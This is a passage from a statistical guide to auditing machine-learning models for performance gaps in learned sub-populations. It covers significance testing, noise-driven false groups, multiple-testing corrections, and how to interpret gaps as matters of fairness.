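| Changes | Record the date and reason for every departure from this plan |

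## Measuring the gap and testing whether it is real

Even if people differ only by random noise, an algorithm that sees their outcomes can sort them into groups that seem to follow different mechanisms or have very different error rates. Auditors therefore find the groups on the discovery data and measure the gap on the audit data.

### The procedure

The auditor freezes the membership rule before anyone looks at outcomes in the audit data. Three steps then remain:

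1. Apply the rule to the audit data and calculate the performance measure in each group.
2. Report each gap with an interval.
3. Correct for the number of gaps tested.

The audit data should also be new to the model under audit, because models usually make smaller errors on their training data.

Let m_i be the performance measure for person i, such as the squared error, and let w_ij be the probability that the rule gives person i of belonging to group j. The group's performance is the weighted average

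M_j = Σ_i w_ij m_i / Σ_i w_ij.

With hard membership, every weight is 0 or 1, so this is an ordinary average. For a false negative rate, the sums include only people with a positive outcome, and m_i is 1 if the model predicted a negative outcome for person i and 0 otherwise.

The gap between group j and everyone else is G_j = M_j − M_rest, where M_rest uses the weights 1 − w_ij. With soft membership, the same person counts partly on both sides, so the auditor cannot treat the two averages as independent. Each person's contribution to the uncertainty is

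d_i = w_ij (m_i − M_j) / W_j − (1 − w_ij)(m_i − M_rest) / W_rest,

where W_j and W_rest are the total weights. The standard error of the gap is √(Σ d_i²), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. If someone appears several times in the data, the auditor should add up that person's contributions before squaring them.

Suppose the audit data for the hospital model in the example specification include 7,500 returning patients, and the rule puts 300 of them in a learned group. The model missed 126 of these 300 patients (42%) and 2,160 of the other 7,200 (30%). The gap is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.3 to 17.7 points.

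### Two ways to find groups in noise

Suppose that the same mechanism, Y = X + ε, generates everyone's outcome, where X and the noise ε are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1 and σ². Group A contains the people whose X and ε have the same sign, and group B contains those whose signs differ.

In group A, the product Xε is always positive. Its average is the average size of X, √(2/π), times the average size of the noise, σ√(2/π), which makes 2σ/π. In group B, the average is −2σ/π. The best line through the origin has a slope equal to the average of XY divided by the average of X², so the slopes are

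1 + 2σ/π in group A and 1 − 2σ/π in group B.

If σ = 1, these are 1.64 and 0.36, and X seems to matter 4.5 times as much in one group as in the other. The mean squared error falls from σ² to

σ²(1 − 4/π²) ≈ 0.595σ²,

a reduction of about 40%. Both groups have an average outcome of 0, so the regularizer in the IM algorithm does not penalize the split. The gain would be just as large with a million people.

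Liu and colleagues prove that such data have zero heterogeneity, but their theorem excludes this split by assuming that X and the noise are independent within each group. In their proof, the only term that could make the gain positive is proportional to the square of the average of Xε in a group, and the assumption sets this average to zero. They justify the assumption by saying that nobody could use unknown noise to make predictions. This is true for new people, but their algorithm has access to the recorded outcomes, which include the noise.

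It is therefore surprising that their estimates approached zero in simulations, especially because the algorithm's update pushes people toward the split by sign. If the two current lines have slopes 1 + d and 1 − d, a person's squared errors under them differ by 4dXε, so everyone whose X and noise share a sign moves toward the steeper line. One possible explanation is that the search stopped too early. Random starting weights produce two slopes that differ by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so a fixed number of steps would make less progress in a larger sample. Running the simulation from many starting points until the weights stop changing would test this. It is also untested whether the estimates stay near zero with several inputs, more than two groups, or more flexible models.

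The second calculation splits the same people at the pooled model's median absolute error, 0.67σ. The half with the larger errors has a mean squared error of 1.86σ², and the other half has 0.14σ². The gap is 13-fold, even though everyone had the same expected squared error before the outcomes were observed.

| Split (σ = 1) | Slopes of the fitted lines | Pooled model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
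| None | 1 | 1 |
| X and noise have the same or opposite signs | 1.64 and 0.36 | 1 and 1 |
| Absolute error above or below the median | 1 and 1 | 1.86 and 0.14 |

The first split creates a false difference in mechanism but no performance gap. The second creates a performance gap even though the slope is the same in both groups. Searches for large errors are prone to the second mistake, but the standard IM algorithm is not, because it ignores differences in noise between groups.

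However, with a predictive family that learns a separate variance for each group, the second split would reduce the average log loss by about 0.33. Letting the variances differ, as recommended earlier, therefore makes checks against noise more important. This reduction exceeds a bound given by Liu and colleagues, who state that the heterogeneity for such a family cannot be more than π times the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.01, the bound would be 0.03, about a tenth of the reduction. Their proof relies on an inequality that they established only for categorical outcomes.

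### Why an inputs-only rule on new data removes both

In new data from the same population, the noise is still independent of X, so any rule that uses only X produces groups that all have a slope of 1 and a mean squared error of σ². Both false findings therefore disappear, apart from sampling error.

New data alone would not be enough. If the auditor split the audit data at the median absolute error again, the 13-fold gap would return. A significance test would not help either, because splitting people by the size of their errors guarantees that one group has larger errors than the other.

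Even when a rule assigns people to groups using only their inputs, new data is needed to check the gap, because a search can pick out a group whose error rate is high by chance. Suppose a search compares 100 separate groups of 100 people each, and the model's true error rate is 20% in all of them. Each observed rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the highest of the 100 will be about 30% on average. In new data, that group's expected error rate is still 20%.

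This protection can also cause the audit to miss real harm. In the 80/20 example, a rule based on X cannot separate the people with an error of 0.16 from those with an error of 2.56, so the audit misses the harm unless another recorded feature predicts membership. Even if the audit finds no gap between the learned groups, the model may still fail people whom the inputs cannot identify.

Repeated outcomes can sometimes solve this problem. If a bank has several past loans for each customer, for example, the auditor can use the earlier loans to assign customers to groups and measure the gap on the later ones. The membership rule can legitimately use the earlier outcomes, provided the bank would also know them when it makes a new decision.

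### Testing the search against noise

Even if no membership rule works, the auditor can test whether the heterogeneity score is higher than noise would produce. The right comparison is the score that the same search reaches on artificial data with a single mechanism. For a numerical outcome, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Fit the pooled model to the discovery data and calculate everyone's residual, the outcome minus the prediction.
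2. Shuffle the residuals among people and add them to the predictions to get artificial outcomes.
3. Run the entire search on these outcomes, with the same number of starting points, and record the best score.
4. Repeat this 199 times and compare the results with the real score.

If none of the artificial scores is as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. This is the probability that the real score would rank highest if the data had one mechanism and the noise were unrelated to the inputs. If the amount of noise varies with the inputs, the auditor can leave each residual with its own person and randomly flip its sign instead.

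Shuffling the outcomes themselves would destroy the relation between X and Y that everyone shares, so all of the variation in Y would become noise. With Y = X + ε and σ = 1, this would double both the noise variance and the gain from splitting by sign. The artificial scores would be too high, and the test could miss real groups.

In the 80/20 example, using two lines instead of one reduces the error from 0.64 to 0. If the noise were normal with the same variance, splitting by sign would reduce the error only to 0.38. A good search would therefore show that something is wrong with the one-line explanation, even though nobody could say which future applicants it fails. This still wouldn't prove that the groups are lasting, because one mechanism with random exceptions could produce the same data.

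The test is much weaker for yes-or-no outcomes. The auditor creates the artificial data by drawing new outcomes from the pooled model's probabilities. A flexible split can separate right predictions from wrong ones in both the real and the artificial data, so both scores may be close to the maximum.

### Stability across reruns

Auditors should repeat the search from different starting points, but agreement between the results is weak evidence that the groups are real. In the first noise example, whether X and ε have the same sign is fixed for each person in the discovery data, so a search could find this split every time even though the groups are not real.

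A better check is to compare the membership rules. The auditor can repeat the search on random halves of the discovery data, fit a rule each time, and apply all the rules to the inputs in the audit data. For each pair of people, the question is whether two rules agree that they belong together. If the groups are equally large and the rules reflect only noise, the rules will disagree on about half of the pairs. (Rules that put nearly everyone in one group will agree for a trivial reason, so the group sizes matter too.)

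The result can also depend on how the auditor divides the data between discovery and audit. Repeating the division shows how much the gap varies, but the auditor should not choose the division with the largest gap. The auditor can safely combine the results into one test of whether the procedure finds any gap by doubling the median of the p-values.

### Intervals and tolerances

The bootstrap is a common alternative to the standard error formula. The auditor draws a random sample of people from the audit data, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. The auditor can also use a permutation test, as one version of FairTree does.

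According to Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, permutation tests assume that the data have the same distribution in every group, while the bootstrap is slow on large datasets and sensitive to how the auditor resamples. They instead use empirical likelihood, which reweights the audit data as little as possible to make the gap equal a candidate value. If a value requires a lot of reweighting, it is implausible and is left out of the confidence interval. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and took far less time to compute than bootstrap intervals.

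Their rule for declaring a model fair is less convincing. They certify the model as fair if the interval includes zero, but small groups have wide intervals and would usually pass. The interval shows that a gap is acceptably small only if its upper end is below the largest acceptable gap.

The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant gap as important. In the Dutch student grant audit, a difference of 2 percentage points was highly significant because the test data included almost 43,000 students. It is more useful to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, as Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) propose in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. They calculate a one-sided lower bound for the gap, which leads to three possible conclusions:

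- If the bound is above the tolerance, the gap is too large.
- If the bound is between zero and the tolerance, there is a gap, but it may be acceptable.
- If the bound is zero, the data do not establish a gap in the specified direction.

In the hospital example, the tolerance is 10 points and the ordinary 95% lower bound is 12 − 1.645 × 2.9 = 7.2 points. The model does worse for this group, but the audit has not shown that the difference exceeds the tolerance.

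The same paper offers more sensitive tests for early warnings, which allow more false alarms when the true gap is close to the tolerance. These would suit the discovery data, where a false alarm leads only to another test. The stricter test is better for the final result.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines a related measure, the significant excess, as the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the hospital example, it is 6.3 points. Averaging the significant excess over groups gives a single score for comparing models, and tiny groups with large but uncertain gaps do not dominate it. A low average can still hide one badly served group, and an excess of zero can mean either that the model treats the group well or that there is too little data to tell.

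### How many people a small group needs

The auditor can calculate in advance whether a group is large enough to test. Suppose the hospital model misses a share p₀ = 30% of returning patients in general and p₁ = 40% in a small learned group. Because the rest of the population is much larger, its rate is known almost exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the audit data must include

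n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 172

returning patients from the group. Since 15% of discharges lead to a return, this means about 1,150 discharges. A group with 2% of the 50,000 discharges in the audit data would have 1,000, which is slightly too few.

Showing that the gap exceeds the tolerance takes more data. If the true gap is 15 points and the tolerance is 10, a one-sided test requires about 600 returning patients, by the same kind of calculation. If the true gap were exactly 10 points, the test would almost never find a violation, no matter how large the sample.

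The usual formulas become unreliable for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of favorable decisions in a group with the share among everyone else. It uses the standard interval only if each side has at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian interval, which starts from a weak assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

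They also calculate the smallest disadvantage that such a test can detect. If 30% of all decisions are unfavorable, at least 6 people in a group of 10 must receive unfavorable decisions for the test to detect a disadvantage. If half of all decisions are unfavorable, at least 9 of the 10 must. If 90% are unfavorable, the group needs at least 35 members, and all of them must receive unfavorable decisions. The Bayesian test is slightly lenient in the first case. If the group's true rate were also 30%, 6 or more unfavorable decisions would occur 4.7% of the time, while a two-sided test at the 5% level should allow about 2.5% in each direction.

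### Correcting for several groups

Testing five groups at the 5% level gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no gap exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five groups is tested at the 1% level. Debelak also uses this correction in FairTree.

The correction for multiple testing should cover every gap the auditor tests on the audit data, including those for named groups and secondary performance measures. It need not cover the thousands of groups searched on the discovery data, because the auditor did not use the audit data to choose among them. But if the auditor revises the groups after seeing the audit results, the next test needs new data.

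The correction also increases the required sample size. With four groups in the hospital example, detecting the difference between 30% and 40% takes about 243 returning patients instead of 172. This is one reason to merge near-duplicate groups before opening the audit data.

Comparing the worst group with the best one is risky because chance always produces some difference. If five groups have the same true error rate and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 4.7 points on average. Comparing each group with everyone else and correcting for the number of tests avoids this problem.

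Bonferroni can be too strict if many groups might have real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that should not have been flagged. For a chosen rate α, the auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m, and flags every group up to that rank. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. With α = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

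### Valid results for many overlapping groups

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed methods to audit very large collections of groups. For a first screening, they control the false discovery rate because they consider a false flag less harmful than wrongly declaring that a model works well for a group. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate in large samples if the groups do not overlap or the performance measure has only two values, such as right and wrong. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the benchmark for each group. On US census data, the share of flags that were false was well below the 10% limit, even for measures that did not meet these conditions.

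For stronger guarantees, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. The auditor resamples the audit data hundreds of times and each time records the largest change in any group's estimated gap. The 95th percentile of these largest changes sets the margin of error. Estimates for small groups change the most, so Cherian and Candès scale the changes by group size to keep the margin for large groups from becoming too wide. The method accounts for the tendency of overlapping groups' estimates to change together, while the Bonferroni correction treats every group as a separate chance of error.

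With this approach, the auditor could also search for groups and measure their gaps on the same data, as long as the bounds cover every group the search could have returned. The possible groups must come from a limited class, such as ranges of age and income. Specifically, the class needs a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which means it cannot divide arbitrarily large sets of people in every possible way. The IM algorithm's unrestricted weights do not meet this condition.

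The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 84% of trials with 100 people and 88% with 1,600. When the class of groups is infinite and the auditor wants to control false discoveries, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data. The auditor can fit a regression tree to one part, treat its leaves as groups, and test them on the other part, which is essentially the procedure for learned sub-populations described above.

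Another option is to test first whether any group has a problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that moves from one setting to another, such as a second hospital. Its method tests whether the move has made performance worse by more than a chosen tolerance in any group above a minimum size. It tests separately for harm from changes in the inputs and from changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. A single overall test needs less data than finding the exact boundaries of the affected group, but after a positive result the auditor still has to work out who is affected.

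### False alarms in the Dutch clustering tool

The original version of hierarchical bias-aware clustering had no detailed method for testing whether the gaps between its clusters were real. Holstege and colleagues added one for their audit of the Dutch student grant checks. They used 80% of the data to form the clusters and choose the minimum cluster size, then used the remaining 20% to compare each cluster with everyone else, applying a Bonferroni correction.

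To check these changes, they simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 people in five clusters of equal size. In one version, the performance measure had the same average in every cluster. The algorithm still found substantial gaps in the data used for clustering, because it looks for clusters with extreme values. In new data, the gaps disappeared on average.

With data splitting alone, the tests falsely flagged at least one cluster much more than 5% of the time. Adding the Bonferroni correction kept the rate of false alarms at or below 5%. In a second version of the simulation, where the averages increased steadily from one cluster to the next, data splitting made these real differences slightly harder to detect, and the correction made them harder still.

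The performance measure can cause a different kind of false alarm. In another simulation, the outcome was equally common in all clusters. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict it and compared the average predictions between clusters. A fitted model gives different predictions to people with different inputs even if those inputs don't help predict the outcome, so an ordinary test often found a significant gap. A permutation test prevented these false alarms by shuffling the outcomes to show how large a gap to expect when inputs and outcomes are unrelated.

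The permutation test is appropriate when the auditor wants to know whether the inputs are really related to the outcome. The ordinary test is better for checking whether the model gives one group higher risk scores, because people in that group receive those scores even if the model learned them from noise.

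## What a performance gap says about fairness

The tests in the previous section can show that a gap is real, but not why the model does worse for one group or whether a better model could avoid the difference. A model with no gap can still treat a group badly.

### Four combinations of mechanism and gap

Two groups may have the same prediction mechanism or different ones, and a model may perform equally well for both or not. All four combinations are possible. The numbers in the table are mean squared errors.

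| | Performance gap | No performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanisms | A single line in the 80/20 example (0.16 and 2.56) | A flexible model that has learned both mechanisms (0 and 0) |
| Same mechanism | One group's outcomes are harder to predict (1.6 and 3.4) | Two bank branches whose customers have similar inputs and repay equally often |

The flexible model makes no errors in the 80/20 example if the data include a feature Z that marks the minority mechanism. According to Petersen (2023), modern medical models are flexible enough to do this even when groups differ a lot, as male and female chest X-rays do. In practice they often don't, because training tends to favor the majority.

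A single model can also predict equally badly for two groups whose outcomes arise through different mechanisms. With a 50/50 split instead of 80/20, the single line has an error of 1 in both groups, although a separate line for each group would predict everyone's outcome perfectly.

The gap in the bottom row comes only from noise. Suppose the best prediction of next year's income is this year's income, with an error variance of 1 for employees and 4 for the self-employed, whatever group they belong to. A group with 80% employees has a mean squared error of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. A group with 20% employees has 3.4. No model could predict better from the same inputs. (If one group's incomes varied more even among people with the same inputs, the mechanism would differ in the strict sense, because it includes the spread of outcomes. The best prediction would still be the same, and no model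 could close that gap either.)

When an audit finds no gap, the auditor has to consider whether it could have detected one. *KAISEN* (2026), which examines audits of clinical risk models, points out that the printed result is the same whether there is no disparity, the audit used the wrong features, or the group was too small.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the error in each group into parts that call for different remedies. For squared error, the parts are:

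- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs. Only new inputs can reduce it.
- Bias is the squared difference between that best prediction and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. A large bias in one group suggests that the model is too rigid to fit it, and a more flexible model may help.
- Variance is the average squared difference between the prediction from one training set and that average prediction. More training data from the group usually reduces it.

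The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂).

Differences in noise and bias between groups can cancel out. If one group has noise of 2 and no bias, while the other has bias of 2 and no noise, the performance gap is zero even though a better model could eliminate all of the second group's error.

A similar formula holds for error rates, except that variance can reduce the error, because an unusual training set may produce the right prediction where the model's usual one is wrong.

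The minority's error of 2.56 in the 80/20 example counts as bias if the inputs include Z, because the best prediction is then −X and the line predicts 0.6X. Without Z, the best prediction from X is 0.6X itself, and the whole error counts as noise. The remedy changes from using a recorded feature to finding one that nobody has recorded. (FairTree uses "variance" differently, for the spread of the residuals.)

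Variance is the easiest part to estimate, since the auditor can retrain the model on different samples and see how much its predictions change. Separating bias from noise is much harder. One indirect method is to train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

in each group, where n is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks with more data, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

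Chen and colleagues used US census data from 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among people who earned that much, the model missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men. The gap in this false negative rate fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, so part of the gap came from a lack of data. The fitted curves implied that gaps of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 points in the false positive rate would remain with unlimited data.

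Two methods of estimating the noise directly gave contradictory results for men. One put the lowest possible error rate at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, but the other put it at no more than 4% for men. An auditor should therefore not rely on a single estimate of this kind.

Clusters can show where additional inputs might help. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into more categories might reduce the gap.

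### The best attainable error

A group's error is easier to interpret when compared with the lowest error a model could achieve for that group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, use this comparison to set a training goal, which is to find a single predictor whose loss in every group is not much larger than the lowest loss any model in a chosen class could achieve for that group.

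The relative regret described earlier expresses the difference as a ratio, R/R* − 1, where R is the model's error in a group and R* is the lowest attainable error. It is zero in both groups of the income example because the model already makes the best possible predictions for each.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, give an example in which the raw errors are misleading. In group 1, the outcome is 2X plus noise with a variance of 1. In group 2, it is 7X plus noise with a variance of 9. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. A line with slope b then has errors of

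(b − 2)² + 1 in group 1 and (b − 7)² + 9 in group 2.

If the groups are equally large, the pooled slope is 4.5 and the errors are 7.25 in group 1 and 15.25 in group 2. The lowest attainable errors are 1 and 9, so the relative regret is 6.25 in group 1 and only 0.69 in group 2. Group 1 is worse off by this measure, although the larger error in group 2 makes its predictions seem worse. Ignoring X and predicting 0 for everyone would reduce group 1's error to 5.

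Han and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieves:

(R₀ − R) / (R₀ − R*),

where R₀ is the error of a simple baseline, here predicting 0 for everyone. A negative share means that the model does worse than the baseline.

| Slope | Error, groups 1 and 2 | Relative regret | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 11.9 and 11.9 | 10.9 and 0.3 | −172% and 94% |
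| 4.5 | 7.3 and 15.3 | 6.3 and 0.7 | −56% and 87% |
| 3.1 | 2.2 and 24.1 | 1.2 and 1.7 | 69% and 69% |

The slope of 5.3 closes the gap, but only by making the predictions for group 1 far worse than using no model. The slope that gives both groups the same share of the possible improvement produces the largest gap of the three.

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) judge a model by the error of its worst-off group instead of by the gap. This often avoids raising one group's error just to match another's. But in this example it also selects the slope of 5.3, because group 2 has so much noise that it remains the worst-off group until the errors are equal.

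An auditor can estimate the lowest attainable error by training a separate model for the group on the discovery data and measuring its error on the audit data. If the group is small, this model may do worse than the pooled one. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose in both because each model had fewer people to learn from. A relative regret near zero is therefore weak evidence if the group's own model had little data. If the lowest attainable error is near zero, the ratio becomes unstable, and the plain difference R − R* is more useful.

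Regret can also be low because the inputs lack useful information about a group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes a lender that approves everyone whose probability of repayment is above 70%. Its scores predict repayment perfectly in group A, while everyone in group B has a score of 0.5, and half of them would repay. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the lender approves every creditworthy applicant in A and none in B. If the recorded inputs contain no more information about repayment in B, regret in B is zero. Repayment in B may really be unpredictable, or the lender may have collected less useful information about that group. Garg and colleagues note that it can be difficult or impossible to tell which.

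### Attributing a gap to inputs or mechanism

Performance can differ because one group has more cases that are hard to predict, or because people with the same inputs have different outcomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method to separate these causes when a model moves from one population to another. An auditor can also use it to compare two groups, A and B. If they are equally large, the steps are:

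1. Train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a person belongs to A or B.
2. Weight each member of A by the predicted probability of belonging to B, and each member of B by the predicted probability of belonging to A. Both groups then have the same mix of inputs, with the most weight on inputs that are common in both.
3. Calculate the model's weighted error in each group.
4. Go from A's ordinary error to A's weighted error, then to B's weighted error, and finally to B's ordinary error. The middle change comes from the mechanism and the other two come from the inputs.

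In the income example, the weights turn both groups into an even mixture of employees and self-employed people, and the weighted error is 2.5 in both groups. The gap of 1.8 therefore consists of 0.9 from the first change in inputs, 0 from the mechanism, and 0.9 from the second change.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether people have a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia without information on education, and its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.29 percentage points of the drop to the mechanism (with a standard error of about 1 point) and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two changes in inputs. This was correct because people in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

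The method needs inputs that occur in both groups, which is a problem for many learned sub-populations. If a membership rule puts everyone over 60 in group B and everyone else in group A, no age occurs in both groups. The classifier in step 1 then separates the groups perfectly, leaving nothing to compare. The definition of a mechanism has the same problem, since knowing someone's group adds nothing once their age is known. Cai and colleagues allow the comparison to use only some of the inputs, so the auditor can leave out age and compare older and younger people with similar values for everything else. The result shows whether the relation between these other inputs and the outcome differs between the two age groups.

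SHIFT, a procedure by Singh and colleagues, adds a second stage to the tests for badly affected groups described earlier. If those tests find harm from changed inputs or a changed mechanism, the second stage checks whether a change in only a few variables could explain the harm.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 3,166 people in Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average. Using the test for a changed mechanism, they found a group, 50.6% of the Louisiana sample, for whom it fell by 19.4%. In the second stage, they identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

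Results from the second stage call for caution because SHIFT treats a set of variables as a possible explanation when its test fails to rule it out, and with little data the test will rule out very little. The explanation was easier to verify in another experiment, where a model for predicting hospital readmissions became less accurate at a second hospital. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as a possible explanation, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a group with a significant drop in accuracy due to changed inputs.

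### The case against equal performance

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* follows a common definition of fairness, under which the fairer of two models is the one with the smaller performance gap. In the example with two slopes, the fairer line by this definition would be the one whose predictions for group 1 are worse than using no model.

Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even if the data represent the population well and the model is the best possible. Groups with different living conditions usually have different inputs or outcomes, and these differences change the best attainable performance. The researchers examine four simple cases, two in which the inputs affect the outcome, as smoking affects the risk of a heart attack, and two in which the outcome affects the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

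| Case | Example | When the best model's gap disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A risk factor is more common in one group but equally dangerous in both | Comparing people with the same inputs |
| Outcome shift | A risk factor is equally common but more dangerous in one group | Comparing people with the same risk score, if the model uses group membership |
| Label shift | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both | Comparing people with the same outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
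| Presentation shift | A disease is equally common but causes different symptoms | Comparing people with the same risk score, if the model uses group membership |

Making the best possible predictions does not guarantee equal average performance in any of these cases. Under label shift, whether a gap appears can depend on the measure. Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and a model flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both. The groups have equal false negative and false positive rates, but 47% of the flagged people in A are sick, compared with 77% in B. A search for different mechanisms could separate these groups because the same symptoms imply different probabilities of disease, even though the disease works the same way in both.

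Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a controlled comparison. To control for inputs, the auditor reweights the whole population so that its inputs are distributed like the group's, then compares the model's error on the reweighted population with its error on the group. If the two errors match, differences in inputs explain the performance gap. They tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in inputs explained much of the gaps when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, which also suggests that the mechanisms differ between groups.

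The controlled comparison cannot show that a gap was unavoidable. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model would pass the comparison if it ignored group membership, because it would make the same mistakes for people with the same inputs in both groups. Relative regret would reveal the poor fit, so an auditor should use both measures.

The main reply to this argument is that a gap still helps identify where to investigate. Pfohl and colleagues accept this and recommend keeping the ordinary comparison alongside the controlled one. The best possible performance for a group also depends on what someone decided to measure. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) distinguish groups for which a model does worse than it could from groups whose outcomes are harder to predict. For the latter, they see different measurements as a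 possible remedy. For example, abdominal ultrasound images tend to be more distorted in patients with obesity. A model may make the best use of these images and still perform poorly for these patients, who might be better served by another kind of examination.

Equal performance is therefore a poor criterion for passing an audit, but a gap is a good reason to investigate. The case for calling the gap unfair is stronger if a better model, more data or an affordable measurement would have prevented the errors.

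### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these methods assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. If it is a less accurate measure of the true outcome in one group than in another, an audit can report a false gap or miss a real one.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a disease. Doctors diagnose all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B. A model that predicts these diagnoses perfectly has no recorded errors in either group, although it misses half of the sick people in B. A model that correctly identifies who is sick and who is not looks worse, because its recorded false positive rate is 11% in B (100 of the 900 people without a diagnosis) and zero in A.

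*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves more generally that when recorded outcomes are wrong more often in one group, a model that satisfies equalized odds on the records will violate it on the true outcomes. The violation gets larger as the model gets better at predicting the records.

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those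 receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit of prediction errors would have missed this problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*.

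In a simplified version, suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of spending in group A and $700 in group B. A model predicts spending perfectly in both groups, so its error and regret are zero in each. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with predicted costs of at least $7,000, patients in B need 10 units of illness to qualify, compared with 7 for patients in A.

A model can show no performance gap even when outcomes arise through different mechanisms in two groups. If the outcome is recorded correctly, a flexible model that learns both mechanisms solves the problem. But if spending is used to measure the need for care, the model learns the unequal spending and carries it into decisions about care. A search for learned sub-populations could still detect the difference, because separate lines fitted to the two groups would show spending rising by $1,000 per unit of illness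 in one and $700 in the other. The auditor should therefore report large differences between the fitted models even when the performance gap is small, and ask people who know the data why the same illness leads to less spending in one group.

To confirm the problem, the auditor needs a second outcome that is closer to what the decision is meant to achieve. In the health care case, Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. If such data isn't available for everyone, the auditor could collect it for a sample, such as patients with similar scores from each group. The second outcome also needs checking, because a measure like the number of recorded diagnoses would have the same fault as cost if doctors diagnosed one group less often.

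The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the harm may differ elsewhere. But the problem can arise wherever the recorded outcome depends on how an institution treats people, such as when arrests are used to measure crime or supervisors' ratings to measure job performance.

People missing from the data can cause similar problems. A bank, for example, learns whether someone repays only if it approved the loan. Pfohl and colleagues show that if both the outcome and group membership influence who enters the data, even the best model for the recorded people may be miscalibrated for the full population. Petersen therefore advises ruling out biased outcomes and biased selection before looking for the causes of a performance gap.

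### Groups that match no protected characteristic

A learned sub-population may be unrelated to sex, ethnicity or any other characteristic that fairness rules usually protect. Researchers disagree about whether a performance gap for such a group is a matter of fairness.

One view is that a performance gap is itself a fairness problem, because people can suffer from bad predictions whether or not anyone has named their group. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* argues that methods built around groups chosen in advance cannot protect groups that become vulnerable later. It proposes limiting the error in any large enough subgroup, then giving everyone else the best predictions possible. Liu and Cui likewise link unfair decisions to models that learn only the patterns of the dominant sub-populations.

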